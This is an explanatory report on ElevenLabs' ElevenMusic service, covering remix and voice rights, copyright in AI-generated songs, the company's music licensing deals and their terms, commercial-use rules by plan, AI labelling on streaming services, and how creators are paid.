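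Copyright may help her if she wrote the words and melody herself, unless she has already permitted remixes. If she only typed a prompt, she probably has no copyright to use. The Decoder's *Elevenlabs now lets you sell AI music you don't own* raises this problem about songs on the separate marketplace. The Music Terms let users keep whatever rights they have in their songs, but only "as between you and ElevenLabs". A contract between those two parties can't create a copyright that binds anyone else.

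In many European countries, authors can also object to a distortion of their work that harms their reputation, though this right too requires a human author. ElevenLabs does not appear to let artists request the removal of a remix simply because they dislike it, and a credit might make matters worse for a songwriter who doesn't want her name on a party version of her song.

### An imitated voice

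Copyright in a composition or recording doesn't cover a voice as such. The Music Terms include two rules meant to protect voices. Users may not put the name of any artist or songwriter, living or dead, in a prompt. They also may not ask for a song that mimics a recording artist's voice or other identifiable characteristics in a way that is misleading or falsely implies the artist's endorsement.

The second rule is open to dispute. A user might argue that an imitation labelled "AI impression" in its title misleads nobody. The terms also don't define "recording artist", so it's unclear whether they protect someone who has released songs only on ElevenMusic.

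Remixing complicates both rules. A listener can remix a Danger Twins track without typing Stroup's name, so if the remix keeps her voice, the listener has obtained it without breaking the rule on prompts. Stroup presumably agreed to this when she joined an album made for remixing. An amateur who recorded herself with Voice to Song may not have realized that strangers could set her voice to other music.

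Crediting the singer is also awkward, because listeners may think she performed a remix that carries her name, but may not know whose voice the model used if it doesn't. Under the Music Terms, a misleading imitation is a breach by the user, but the terms include no procedure the singer can use to have it removed.

She could turn to the law, but protection varies. Tennessee, for instance, protects a person's voice by statute. Taylor Swift's company has applied for US trademarks on two audio clips of her voice, according to PYMNTS, but no US court has clearly established that a trademark can stop AI imitations of a speaking voice.

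### Artists' praise and outsiders' doubts

The people ElevenLabs quotes are enthusiastic. Stroup said the app closely mirrors the way she works and gives her new ways to reach fans. Kevin Jonas Sr., who founded Jonas Group Entertainment, said fans want to feel part of the music and that ElevenMusic lets them "step into" a song. Hylton praised ElevenLabs' intention to "build with creators". None of them is neutral, since Stroup performs on the second album, Jonas manages her and Hylton produced it. Their praise shows that some professionals welcome remixing on terms they have agreed to, but it is weak evidence of what the thousands of other artists on the service think.

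Derek Cournoyer, who leads music strategy at ElevenLabs, called the app a "new gateway into DJing". It may teach people to hear how tempo or instruments change a song, but users can make a remix without choosing records, matching beats or responding to a crowd, which DJs also learn to do.

Outsiders have mostly raised questions about permission and trust. The person who posted ElevenMusic on the tech product site Product Hunt liked the idea of a catalogue that listeners could rework, but asked whether the original artist automatically gets a share when someone remixes a song or has to opt in, according to the launch tracker hunted.space. ElevenLabs had not settled either point in its launch announcement. The newsletter Generative AI Art wondered whether licensing and royalties would be enough to make AI music feel legitimate to creators who distrust it.

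PYMNTS argued that when anyone can generate a legally cleared track in seconds, music is no longer scarce and trust becomes more valuable. Listeners will want to know that an artist is real and that a voice belongs to the person it sounds like. ElevenMusic could partly address this by showing who wrote each track's words, who sang it and which earlier song it came from. The track labels uStack found distinguish originals from remixes but don't include those details.

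## What "fully licensed" means

In its April press release, ElevenLabs called the relaunched ElevenMusic "fully licensed" and "artist-first by design", according to the trade magazine Billboard. On its own website, ElevenLabs applied the phrase to the model underneath, describing the app as "built on top of our fully licensed music model". The two claims differ, because a service like this needs three separate permissions:

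- to train a model on existing songs
- to let users alter a particular song, as in a remix
- to let users publish, sell or otherwise use what the model produces.

Having one of these permissions doesn't imply having the others. A songwriter who lets ElevenLabs train on her ballad hasn't agreed to let users remix it as techno. Users get the third permission mainly from their contract with ElevenLabs, but the songwriter's publisher can limit which uses the company can offer.

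### What each agreement allows

Four agreements are known in some detail or have featured in ElevenLabs' publicity for the models. SourceAudio, a marketplace that licenses music for film, television and advertising, announced its deal in July 2025. Kobalt and Merlin followed in August, and Believe, a French company that distributes music for labels and artists, confirmed a deal in April 2026. None of the contracts is public, and most information about them comes from press releases, interviews and messages to Kobalt's clients that reporters obtained.

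| Partner | Date made public | Training on songs | Altering a particular song | Using what the model produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SourceAudio | July 22, 2025 | Yes, if the owner accepts the deal | No permission reported | Intended for commercial use, full terms not public |
| Kobalt (compositions) | August 5, 2025 | Yes, for eligible songs whose writers opt in | No permission reported | Background music, novelty songs and social media content |
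| Merlin (recordings) | August 5, 2025 | Yes, for recordings that members opt in | No permission reported | Not public |
| Believe | April 30, 2026 | Probably, terms not public | Not public | Not public |

No known term in these agreements lets ElevenMusic users remix a partner's songs, so remixing in the app depends on permission from the artists whose tracks are there. ElevenLabs' agreement with Universal explicitly covers remixes and mashups, but for a separate platform.

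SourceAudio (2025) promised ElevenLabs access to "millions of pre-cleared songs" from a network of more than 4,000 catalogues. These include independent labels and libraries of production music, which is written for programmes and advertisements. Owners had opted 14 million songs into SourceAudio's AI licensing programme, but ElevenLabs may have used far fewer. Drew Silverstein, who runs AI strategy at SourceAudio, said in Music AI's *Building a Fair Future for AI and Music* that owners are opted out by default and decide on each deal after seeing its terms. Digital Music News' *ElevenLabs Comes Out Swinging With an AI Music Generator* also found it unclear whether every track was usable. SourceAudio pays owners up front or over the life of a deal, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *SourceAudio Establishes the First Scalable, Fully Cleared AI Music Dataset Licensing Marketplace*, but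 the price ElevenLabs paid is not public.

Kobalt's agreement is worldwide and lasts two years, Billboard reported. If it began when the companies announced it, it ends in August 2027. Neither company has explained what would then happen to models already trained on Kobalt's songs. Removing a song from a trained model is difficult and usually means retraining the model without it.

Few of Kobalt's best-known songs are likely to qualify. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt’s AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing ‘parity’*, Kobalt must control all of a song's mechanical rights, which cover copying the composition, and Merlin must have cleared the matching recording. A song is therefore excluded if another writer's publisher controls a share of those rights or if a major label owns the recording. Kobalt has more than a million songs, but it hasn't published how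 many qualify or how many writers opted in. More songs could become eligible as ElevenLabs licenses recordings from other companies.

According to Billboard, Kobalt also told its writers that the model's output would contain no lyrics, song titles or names of artists, writers, publishers or labels, and "no identifiable soundalikes". The rule on lyrics presumably applies only to lyrics from existing songs, since the model can sing new ones. Music Business Worldwide reported that an outside company acceptable to both sides would detect and block copyrighted material in the output. The ban on artists' and songwriters' names in prompts supports these safeguards, and ElevenLabs also bans song titles, album titles and the names of publishers or labels.

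Kobalt also told its writers to expect watermarks and fingerprinting, which help trace where generated songs end up. But ElevenLabs tells users in its Music Terms of October 2026 that it "does not warrant that any Output carries a watermark". The company could still be marking every song, but an outsider who finds no watermark in a track can't conclude that it came from somewhere else.

Merlin represents 30,000 independent labels and distributors, which account for about 15% of the recorded music market. All of its deals are opt-in. A source told Billboard that Merlin's agreement with ElevenLabs has safeguards and a payment structure similar to Kobalt's. The agreement's duration is not public.

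### Which songs trained the model

ElevenLabs announced the Kobalt and Merlin agreements on the day it released its first music model, but said in its press release that they were for "Eleven Music Pro, a subsequent model", due in the following months. It credited the first model to "a range of partners" without naming them. Music Business Worldwide reported that the basic version was trained on production music, which fits the SourceAudio deal.

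ElevenLabs does not appear to have released a model called Eleven Music Pro. At both April launches, the app ran on the model from August 2025. Unless the company had updated that model with new songs, the "fully licensed" model of April 29 contained no Kobalt or Merlin material. Believe is also an unlikely source, since it confirmed its licence only on April 30.

Music v2, released in May 2026, may be the promised Pro model under another name. But in announcing it, ElevenLabs mentioned only "recent licensing collaborations with Believe", not Kobalt or Merlin. This omission doesn't disprove the claim, because a model trained entirely on licensed production music would still be fully licensed in the first sense. But it means the best-documented agreement may not apply to the songs the model learned from.

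### How the training royalty works

Kobalt told its writers that they would receive a "pro-rata share of a royalty pool". Each share depends on how many of a writer's works ElevenLabs used for training, compared with everyone else's. A source close to the deal told Billboard that the calculation also takes account of how popular the songs are on other digital services, using measures that Kobalt calls "digital proxies". The source would not specify them. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

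payment = pool × (songs × weight) ÷ (total of songs × weight for all participants)

Here the weight stands for the average popularity of a writer's songs. The following example uses invented writers and figures, with a pool of $100,000.

| Invented writer | Songs used | Weight | Songs × weight | Payment | Payment if all weights were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 200 | 1 | 200 | $20,000 | $74,074 |
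| Joel | 50 | 6 | 300 | $30,000 | $18,519 |
| Mara | 20 | 25 | 500 | $50,000 | $7,407 |
| Total | 270 | | 1,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Ines receives $100 a song and Mara $2,500. The undisclosed weights therefore matter at least as much as the number of songs, and a writer deciding whether to opt in can't estimate her share without them. New participants also reduce everyone else's payment unless the pool grows. If they added another 1,000 weighted songs, Ines's payment would fall to $10,000.

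As Kobalt described it, the payment doesn't depend on what users generate. Even if thousands of them generated music that resembled Ines's, her share would stay the same. The pool is also separate from what ElevenMusic pays artists for streams.

Music Business Worldwide reported that royalties from ElevenLabs are split about equally between compositions and recordings. On streaming services, compositions typically receive about a quarter. Publishers often blame that lower share on section 115 of the US Copyright Act, which also provides the set royalty for cover versions. They argue that the section keeps them from negotiating freely, but no such set rate applies to AI training.

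Kobalt protected the equal split with a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitles it to any better terms that ElevenLabs gives a record company. Music Business Worldwide suggested that this might make a deal less attractive to large labels. Universal still signed one in 2026, though it isn't public whether the clause applies to it.

The size of the pool is unknown. A Kobalt representative said the agreement "includes revenue sharing", according to ETCentric's *ElevenLabs Debuts Eleven Music with Kobalt, Merlin Backing*, so the pool probably grows with ElevenLabs' music income. No payment figures appear to have been published since. After the April relaunch, Billboard and PYMNTS reported that it was unclear whether the same arrangement would apply to the consumer service.

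### Believe's licence and the TuneCore block

Believe confirmed licensing agreements with ElevenLabs and Udio, but not how many songs they covered or for how long, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks*. It announced at the same time that it and TuneCore, its service for artists who release their own music, had begun automatically blocking tracks made wholly or partly with unlicensed AI services. Denis Ladegaillerie, Believe's chief executive, called these services "pirate studios" and counted Suno, which major labels were suing, among them.

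Believe's software identifies which AI model made a track. Ladegaillerie called it "99% reliable" but didn't explain what the figure measured. If it means that the software wrongly flags 1% of human-made tracks, a distributor checking 10,000 of them would block 100 by mistake.

Ladegaillerie argued that anyone who distributes infringing tracks risks being sued, and that fraudsters use AI tracks to collect streaming royalties. Weeks earlier, TuneCore had settled a lawsuit led by Universal over manipulated audio, but he denied that this had influenced the policy. Believe also has a commercial interest in the distinction, because it sells licences to AI companies.

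The block probably affected only a small part of the AI music in circulation. Music Business Worldwide cited a review of 1,551 AI-made recordings, which found that more than 90% of the most popular AI tracks on streaming services came from Suno. DistroKid, a TuneCore competitor, distributed over three quarters of them.

The policy still made a training licence useful to musicians, because TuneCore would reject a song made with Suno but had no reason under this policy to reject one made with ElevenMusic. ElevenLabs' advantage shrank on September 8, when Believe signed an agreement with Suno. Tracks from Suno's new licensed model will become eligible for distribution, a change Believe (2026) attributed to "the progress achieved in recent months for artists". The announcement doesn't extend this to songs from Suno's older models.

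### Does the earlier consent cover a fan service?

In the 2025 email inviting its writers to take part, which Billboard obtained, Kobalt described a different product from the one ElevenLabs launched in April 2026. The "basic concept" was a "scalable, AI-driven production music library" for studios, brands and creators, including background music, novelty songs and "UGC-safe content for social platforms", meaning music that people can safely add to their own posts. Kobalt also assured writers that the model was "not meant to replace traditional uses" of their songs. Billboard called the move to ordinary fans a significant shift in the business plan.

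A songwriter could reasonably object to that. She may have agreed because she rarely writes background music and had little to lose from a machine that makes it. But streaming is one of the main traditional uses of a song, and fans who spend time with ElevenMusic may listen to her less. If Kobalt had described a fan service, she might have refused or asked for more money.

ElevenLabs could point out that its August 2025 announcement listed "everyday users" among the model's intended users, and that novelty songs and social media posts already went beyond advertising agencies. The email was also a summary, and the contract may allow more than it described. The fan service needs no new permission if the contract lets ElevenLabs train a model and use it in any product, but the company may have to ask again if the contract names the permitted products. Even if no new permission is needed, the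 objection would have moral force, because the writers based their decision on a narrower description.

The same question applies to SourceAudio's catalogues, which are more likely to have been used to train the model behind the April launches. The catalogues' owners were supposed to see the intended uses before opting in. SourceAudio spoke publicly of "real-world commercial use cases", but it is not known whether the terms mentioned a consumer streaming app.

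None of the companies appears to have answered this objection. Their responses from August 2025 came before the fan service existed:

- Kobalt did not reply to Billboard and declined to comment to Music Business Worldwide.
- ElevenLabs referred Billboard to its press release and blog post.
- Merlin's chief executive, Jeremy Sirota, said the agreement's "consents, compensation, and guardrails" reflected its mission to protect artists' work.

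In April 2026, Derek Cournoyer of ElevenLabs said the company was building "with the artist and songwriter communities, not around them", but he did not say whether the earlier consent covered the new service.

### Who gives the consent

Under an opt-in agreement, someone other than the artist may make the decision. Kobalt's representative said artists had to opt in voluntarily, but Merlin's members are labels and distributors. According to AXS TV, Billboard reported in April that labels and publishers might be able to use common language in US contracts to opt artists' works into AI training without asking each artist.

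Believe was among the companies that had added AI training rights to recent contracts, according to Wieduwilt's (2026) account of the same investigation, *Labels are quietly adding AI training rights to record contracts*. Some artists negotiated the right to approve individual uses, but that right did not cover licences for a label's whole catalogue. In June, 31 music organisations warned against the misuse of artists' and songwriters' rights in AI deals. Music Business Worldwide reported that Roberto Neri, head of the British songwriters' association The Ivors Academy, objected to "default opt-ins".

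These reports show how a model could be fully licensed by the companies that control the rights while some of the musicians had no say, but they don't show that ElevenLabs used anyone's work without permission.

### What outsiders can verify

ElevenLabs has not published a list of the songs it used to train its music models, and no independent audit of the models appears to be public. Its partners have announced their agreements with the company, but outsiders can't confirm that the models were trained only on songs those agreements cover.

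ElevenLabs has also softened its most specific licensing claim. It originally announced that Music v2 "is trained only on licensed data", as quoted in Chowdhry's *ElevenLabs Introduces Music v2 With Advanced Genre Switching*, and The AI Musicpreneur repeated the claim. The post now describes a model "built in partnership with artists, labels, and publishers", which could be true even if some of the training data was unlicensed. ElevenLabs may have rewritten the original sentence because it also promised "no restrictions on how you deploy it", which conflicts with the limits in the Music Terms. The company's April post about the app still calls the model fully licensed.

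California law required developers to post a summary of their training data by January 1, 2026, including whether it contains copyrighted material, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law doesn't require a list of songs, and the summary can be general. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure* lists users' own content and "certain other licensed content" among the sources, so a songwriter can't tell from it whether her work was included. It is unclear whether ElevenLabs has posted a similar summary for its music models.

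The European Union requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content for general-purpose models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency*. A model that only makes music may not count as general-purpose.

Certification would give outsiders more evidence for the "fully licensed" claim. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit founded by Ed Newton-Rex, verifies that AI developers have not used copyrighted work without a licence, according to the distributor Unchained Music (2026). ElevenLabs' announcements of its first music model, of Music v2 and of the app don't mention such a certificate.

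Researchers could also test whether a model reproduces recognizable passages from songs that ElevenLabs never licensed. A close match would be evidence against the company's claim. Finding none would prove little, because a model can be trained on a song without being able to reproduce it, and filters that block copying would hide some matches.

Critics have questioned ElevenLabs' openness about its training data more than they have produced evidence that it used unlicensed songs. In *ElevenLabs and ethics of genAI for music*, sixpeas recalled that the company declined to tell VentureBeat in May 2024 what data it had used to train an early music model. That was more than a year before the first public release, and it is unclear whether the later models build on the early one. ElevenLabs says it has trained on cleared content from the start, according to PYMNTS. No lawsuit over its music training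 data seems to have been reported, but rights holders may have little basis for one while they can't see what the data contains.

In *ElevenLabs and the new logic of licensed AI music*, Kerr credits the company for treating training as something to negotiate and pay for, but notes that the framework is not comprehensive. The Music Terms make users responsible for "reviewing Output for clearance" before they use or publish a song, so a training licence does not guarantee that every song is safe to release.

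## What users may do with a finished song

When Music v2.5 came out in September 2026, Mulliner told users that they have "rights to what you make in ElevenMusic" on both the free and Pro plans. Those rights come from a contract with ElevenLabs. Users can do certain things with a song without the company objecting, but they may be unable to stop others from doing the same.

### Permission, ownership and copyright

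Suppose Leah types "a cheerful country song about a lost dog" and sells the result to a pet-food company for $200. Her contract with ElevenLabs lets her sell it, possibly with conditions. ElevenLabs also leaves her any rights in the song, so it can't later claim the track as its own. When an AI music service tells users that they own their songs, it usually means that it won't compete with them for whatever rights exist.

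Copyright comes from the law instead, and it binds people who have never dealt with ElevenLabs. If a rival pet-food company copies Leah's song into its own advertisement, she needs a copyright to stop it, and she has one only if a person created enough of the song. Otherwise the rival can use the song for free, even though her customer paid $200 for it. In that case Leah did nothing wrong by selling the song, but her customer got only a file and permission to use it, not exclusivity.

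Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights* makes the same point about Suno, which assigns its own rights in certain songs to paying subscribers. A company can only assign rights it has, so the assignment doesn't show that a copyright exists. As The Decoder noted, ElevenLabs doesn't promise exclusivity either. Its *Music Marketplace Addendum* (2026), the contract for its separate licensing marketplace, warns that tracks there may be "similar or identical to content generated by other users". Two people could therefore sell nearly the same song without copying each other.

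Kevin Jonas Sr. and Roahn Hylton praised ElevenMusic for leaving ownership with artists, in statements Music Business Worldwide published at the relaunch. That ownership may be worth very little to someone who made a song by typing one sentence, but it is worth something to the songwriters on Eleven Album Vol. 2, who presumably wrote their own words and tunes.

### What US copyright protects

In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't make a user the author of the result, given how the technology then worked. A prompt conveys ideas, and copyright protects only the particular way someone expresses an idea. The same prompt can also produce very different results, which suggests that the user doesn't control the expression. Prompting repeatedly doesn't make the user an author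 either, because the user is still choosing among things the machine made.

The Copyright Office said that people can hold copyright in some work made with AI. A person keeps the copyright in her own work if it remains perceptible in the output, and she may gain one by creatively arranging or modifying AI material. The Office also considered image tools that let users select and regenerate part of a picture, much as inpainting does with a song. It said such editing could be enough for copyright in some cases, depending on how much control the user had.

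Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had applied to register the copyright in an image and named his AI system as its sole author. The court held that US copyright law requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026. Because the application named no human author, the case didn't settle how much a person has to contribute.

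Applied to ElevenMusic's tools, the Office's approach would probably give these results:

| What the user contributes | What US copyright probably covers |
|---|---|
| A prompt only | Nothing |
| Her own lyrics | The lyrics, but not the tune or the recording |
| Words and a melody sung into Voice to Song | The words and melody, and perhaps her singing if it remains audible |
| Many generated takes, chosen and rearranged in Composer | Possibly the selection and arrangement, but not the sounds themselves |
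| Her band's recording with a new AI bridge | The band's song and recording, but not the new bridge |

The AI Musicpreneur says that creators don't own the music they sell on ElevenLabs' marketplace, citing the Copyright Office. This is correct about the copyright in a song made only from a prompt, but too broad for the cases in the other rows. If Leah had written the lyrics, she could stop the rival from using her words, but the rival could still take an instrumental passage.

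US authors generally need to register a work with the US Copyright Office before suing over it, and the Office expects them to disclose any substantial AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim.

### Testing "cleared for broad commercial use"

ElevenLabs announced its first music model on August 5, 2025, describing it as "cleared for broad commercial use" in a post reproduced in The Express Tribune's *ElevenLabs unveils AI music generator for commercial use*. ElevenLabs' terms in force that day were much narrower. Free users could use songs only for personal, non-commercial purposes. Paying users could use them commercially, but not in television, film or "other visual media", nor in broadcast advertisements, commercial video games or large public events.

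Read literally, "other visual media" would include YouTube videos, which are one of the most obvious places to use a cheap song. Subscribers below the Enterprise level also couldn't make songs available to a brand, agency, studio or similar organization, although how far that rule reaches depends on a definition in another contract. ElevenLabs was advertising the model to such organizations at the time.

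The claim was therefore false for the free plan and overstated for the others. In the company's defence, its post linked to details of the supported uses, and paying users had some commercial rights from the first day. ElevenLabs also seems to have still been working out the rules, since versions of the terms are dated August 4, 5, 14 and 18.

| Date of terms | Free plan | Main exclusions on paid plans below Enterprise | Plans that allowed release to streaming services |
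|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2025 | No commercial use | TV, film and other visual media, broadcast advertisements, commercial games, large events | Creator, Pro, Scale, Business |
| August 14, 2025 | No commercial use | Offline TV, radio, film and advertisements, large events, libraries of more than 100 songs | Starter, Creator, Pro, Scale, Business |
| November 25, 2025 | No commercial use | Varied by plan, but all excluded film, TV, offline commercial use and physical media | Creator, Pro, Scale, Business |
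| October 9, 2026 | Commercial use with a credit, but no downloads | Film, TV, radio and larger commercial games | Creator, Pro, Scale, Business, Enterprise |

The mid-August revision, which ElevenLabs (2025) has archived, loosened the rules considerably. It limited most of the exclusions to offline media, which allowed songs in online videos and online advertising, and it dropped the ban on commercial games. The August 18 version cut the maximum size of a song library from 100 tracks to 25.

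In November 2025, ElevenLabs tightened the rules again for new customers. Creator subscribers could use songs in online advertisements in September, but under the November terms new customers needed the Scale or Business plan to do so. New Creator subscribers could share songs on social media and release them on streaming services, but they couldn't use them in podcasts, sponsored posts or work for clients. The Pro plan also allowed use in small independent games and in unsponsored podcasts and videos. Customers on every plan below Enterprise had to credit ElevenLabs.

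The 2026 terms are far more generous, replacing most of these plan-by-plan lists with one broad permission and requiring a credit only from free users. This change probably came before October, because *ElevenLabs Music* (2026), an August 7 guide from the video-software company invideo, already describes the standard plans as excluding only film, TV and "Studio Games". Under ElevenLabs' definition, a commercial game is not a Studio Game if it has earned less than $500,000 since release and its developer or publisher made less than $1 million from all its games in the last financial year. A developer whose game later exceeds these limits has 60 days to move to a plan that covers it.

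Users on the free plan may now use songs commercially but, unlike users on paid plans, can't download them, so it is unclear how they would get a song into a video.

These plans are for ElevenCreative and the API. The consumer app also has plans called Free and Pro, so a musician who looks up "Pro" in the wrong document could easily misunderstand her rights.

### ElevenMusic's own rules

ElevenLabs originally designed ElevenMusic mainly for music that stayed in the app. In its June product comparison, the company gave the app's main use as "personal music creation and community". It described songs from ElevenCreative and the API as cleared for commercial use, and presented those two products as the professional side of its music business. An artist could publish a song on ElevenMusic and try to earn money from it there, but taking it elsewhere was harder. Pro allowed only ten lossless downloads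 a month, and neither ElevenLabs' older help page nor The AI Musicpreneur mentions any for free users.

The download allowances announced on September 11 are five a day on the free plan and 400 a month on Pro. Free users can therefore make up to 150 downloads in a 30-day month, 15 times what paying subscribers had before. The quotas for creating songs use the same numbers, so if they still apply, users on either plan can download everything they make except remixes of other artists' songs.

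A user who can download a song may still be restricted in how they use it. Mulliner says commercial rights vary by plan and refers readers to the app's terms of use for details. Free users can reportedly use their songs commercially if they add the credit "Made with ElevenMusic", while only songs made on Pro may be released on streaming services.

ElevenLabs' September announcement confirms neither condition. Both are plausible, because the company's October terms for its other music products also require free users to give a credit and bar them from releasing songs to streaming services. Anyone planning to make money from a song should check the app's current terms first, especially since ElevenLabs has often changed the terms for its other music products.

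ElevenLabs and Suno also grant rights at different times. On ElevenMusic, a user gets rights to a track when she creates it. Under Suno's rules that took effect on September 3, described in its *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, a user gets commercial rights to songs she downloads while she is a paying subscriber. A Suno subscriber who cancels before downloading a song she made may therefore lose the chance to sell it.

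### Open for originals, closed for remixes

A walled garden, as the trade calls it, is a service that lets people play songs inside it but not download them or release them elsewhere. Dynamoi's *Which AI music generators allow commercial distribution* applies the term to Udio. Bloomberg's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025) reported that many subscribers were furious when Udio stopped them from taking songs out of the app in October 2025 as part of a settlement with Universal.

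Closed services appeal to record labels and publishers because AI songs that never leave an app can't compete with the labels' own releases on Spotify or take a share of the royalties there. It is also easier to count plays and pay the right people when all the listening happens in one place. The restriction is worse for users, who can't put the song in a video or release it elsewhere, and may lose it if the company closes.

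Services can also be partly closed. Suno allows downloads but limits their number, which it says makes it "harder for bad actors to mass-export music". Since September, ElevenMusic has let users download original songs but publish and play remixes of other artists' tracks only inside the service.

A song counts as "original" here if it doesn't depend on another artist's track, so a song made from a five-word prompt qualifies, while a remix doesn't, even if a musician spent a week working carefully on it. This rule is reasonable if the aim is to protect the first artist, as Mulliner says it is. The remix may contain that artist's words and melody, and once a file leaves the app, ElevenLabs can't control where it goes or easily pay the artist for its use.

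As Mulliner words it, the block covers only tracks that draw on other artists' songs, so users should still be able to download a remix of their own song or a track based on a reference recording they made themselves. The block probably also covers a remix of a remix, if the app tracks which songs each remix draws on. Mulliner doesn't mention an exception for remixes that the original artist is happy to have released. The block can't stop someone from recording a remix as it plays, although releasing that recording could infringe the original artist's copyright.

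### Four songs and where they can go

Suppose a vlogger on ElevenMusic's free plan wants to use one of her songs in a sponsored video. She can download the song as one of her five daily downloads. If the reported condition is right, she can use it in the video with the credit "Made with ElevenMusic". She shouldn't promise the sponsor that nobody else will have the same music, because she probably has no copyright in a song made only from a prompt. A television version of the advertisement would be riskier, because ElevenLabs excludes TV on its other standard music plans and might do so here.

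A Pro subscriber who wants her song on Spotify generally has to go through a distributor, which will usually ask her to confirm that she has the necessary rights. TuneCore, one such distributor, blocks songs from unlicensed AI services, but that policy does not exclude hers. She may still have trouble acting against copies. For example, YouTube's Content ID, which finds copies of registered recordings in other people's videos, is only for people with exclusive rights to the material.

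When the user made the song also matters. Under ElevenLabs' October terms for its other products, upgrading extends the better plan's rights to every song already in the account. But the reported ElevenMusic rule requires a song to have been made on Pro, and Mulliner says rights attach when a song is created. Someone who made a song on the free plan can't safely assume that paying $9.99 to upgrade will let her release it. She may need to generate it again after upgrading, and the new take won't sound the same.

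Users can't download a remix of another artist's song, even if they pay for Pro, so they have no file to send to Spotify. They can publish the remix on ElevenMusic, where it may earn money. For a wider release, their best option is to ask the song's writer for permission and record a new version outside the app.

ElevenMusic subscribers who cancel keep their rights to songs they have already made, according to Mulliner. ElevenLabs has a similar rule for its other music plans, where a song stays under the terms of the plan on which the user created it. A song made on Pro and released to Spotify can therefore stay there after the subscription ends.

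It makes sense for subscribers to download all their songs before cancelling. Someone with 300 songs left to download could get them all within one month's Pro allowance, but would need 60 days on the free plan, which allows five downloads a day. The free plan also has less storage, if the limits from the spring still apply, and ElevenLabs doesn't explain in its announcement what happens to songs that no longer fit.

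### Labels on streaming services

ElevenLabs' October terms for its other music products make users responsible for following each streaming service's rules on disclosing AI, including labels and tags. The company may mark songs as AI-generated, but under the terms this doesn't fulfil users' own legal duties to disclose. ElevenMusic users who release songs on other services will be subject to those services' rules regardless of their contract with ElevenLabs.

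Those rules differ widely. David Hill, a radio editor, compared five services in an opinion column for Barrett Media soon after the April relaunch:

- Spotify adopted a disclosure standard from DDEX, an industry body that sets formats for music data, in September 2025. The standard lets labels and distributors state which parts of a song AI made, such as the vocals or the instruments.
- Apple Music introduced what it calls Transparency Tags in March 2026.
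- TikTok penalizes accounts immediately for unlabelled AI content.
- Deezer labels AI music and removes it from its automatic recommendations.
- Bandcamp bans it.

A musician could thus release an ElevenMusic song on Spotify with a credit, lose most of her chance of being recommended on Deezer, and have to keep the song off Bandcamp.

Hill thinks listeners should always be told when a song is AI-generated. He argues that AI is making the supply of music effectively unlimited, and that listeners need clear labels to choose what to hear. He also expects labeling to help companies like ElevenLabs, because artists would see accountability built into the product instead of having to rely on the companies' promises. He cites Deezer research in which 80% of people wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music and 52% thought it didn't belong in the main charts alongside human-made music.

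The survey is good evidence of what people want for songs made entirely by AI, but it is less helpful for the mixed songs that ElevenMusic encourages. A singer who writes a ballad, sings it into her phone and has the model add a band has made something quite different from a song generated from a ten-word prompt, yet a single "AI" label would apply to both. Hill concedes that nobody has found a clear line, since many producers use AI for mastering, the final polish of a recording, but would never think of their music as AI-made. Labels that name the AI-made parts, as the DDEX standard allows, describe such songs much better than a yes-or-no tag.

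Whether AI songs should compete in the main charts is a separate issue. Some people once thought rap needed its own commercial tracking, and it went on to transform the main charts. Hill replies that people made rap, whereas a machine can make thousands of songs while a human artist makes one. That is a reason to worry about AI songs crowding out others in a ranking, but the case for labeling them doesn't depend on it, since a service could label a song and still let it compete.

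If a service stops recommending songs labelled as AI, as Deezer does, uploaders have a reason not to disclose that they used it, and a system that relies on disclosure will mostly penalize honest people. Services can reduce the problem by detecting AI songs themselves, but detectors make mistakes, and a human musician whose song is falsely labelled could lose listeners. A service that wants voluntary disclosure would do better to penalize only uploaders who lie about using AI.

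## How creators are paid

Artists can earn money when other people play songs they publish on ElevenMusic. ElevenLabs says their earnings depend on listener engagement, eligibility thresholds and the platform's revenue. Kobalt's songwriters and other rights holders receive separate training royalties, which don't depend on plays in the app.

### Who qualifies

ElevenLabs leaves the details to a contract called the Creator Royalty Terms, and its launch announcement gives no figures. No press report seems to quote the contract either. The thresholds in circulation come from The AI Musicpreneur, whose review in May 2026 listed three conditions:

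- a Pro subscription, at $9.99 a month or $7.99 a month if paid yearly
- 11,000 lifetime streams on ElevenMusic
- 50 followers.

The 11,000-stream threshold is presumably a play on the company's name. A screenshot in Wieduwilt's tutorial for the same site supports most of the list. It shows a dialog box in the app with three goals, which are to subscribe to Pro, reach 11,000 streams and build a following. ElevenLabs' help page also lists royalties as a benefit of Pro. Wieduwilt is the only source for the figure of 50 followers, and ElevenMusic has sponsored his newsletter. ElevenLabs does not appear to have announced a change to the thresholds since May, but it is worth checking the contract before subscribing in order to earn.

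Artists can collect streams and followers on the free plan, and Wieduwilt recommends that they build an audience there first and upgrade once they are getting streams. An artist who takes eight months to reach 11,000 streams would save about $80 by waiting. Wieduwilt also writes that payouts "activate" when an artist meets all three conditions, so the first 11,000 streams probably earn nothing.

The thresholds help ElevenLabs sell subscriptions too. The dialog box that lists them has an "Upgrade to Pro" button.

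### How the pool is divided

Payouts depend on an artist's share of all streams on the platform, according to Wieduwilt. This is a pro-rata pool:

payout = pool × (artist's streams ÷ total streams)

The AI Musicpreneur also calls these "per-stream payouts", but the formula has no fixed rate per stream. Each stream is worth the pool divided by the total number of streams, so its value changes with both. ElevenLabs uses the word "engagement", which could also include measures such as how long people listen or how often they remix a song. It is also unclear how much of a song someone has to play for it to count as a stream.

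Spotify uses the same basic formula and publishes more of the numbers. It pays out roughly two thirds of its music revenue. Of every $100, about $53 goes to the owners of recordings and $13 to songwriters and their publishers. If an artist accounts for 1% of the streams in a country, her label or distributor receives 1% of the recording royalties there and pays her according to their contract. Artists publish directly on ElevenMusic, so they presumably keep their whole payout.

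ElevenLabs does not appear to have disclosed how large its pool is, what share of ElevenMusic's revenue goes into it, or how many streams the service gets. PYMNTS reported after the relaunch that the company had not disclosed the payout structure.

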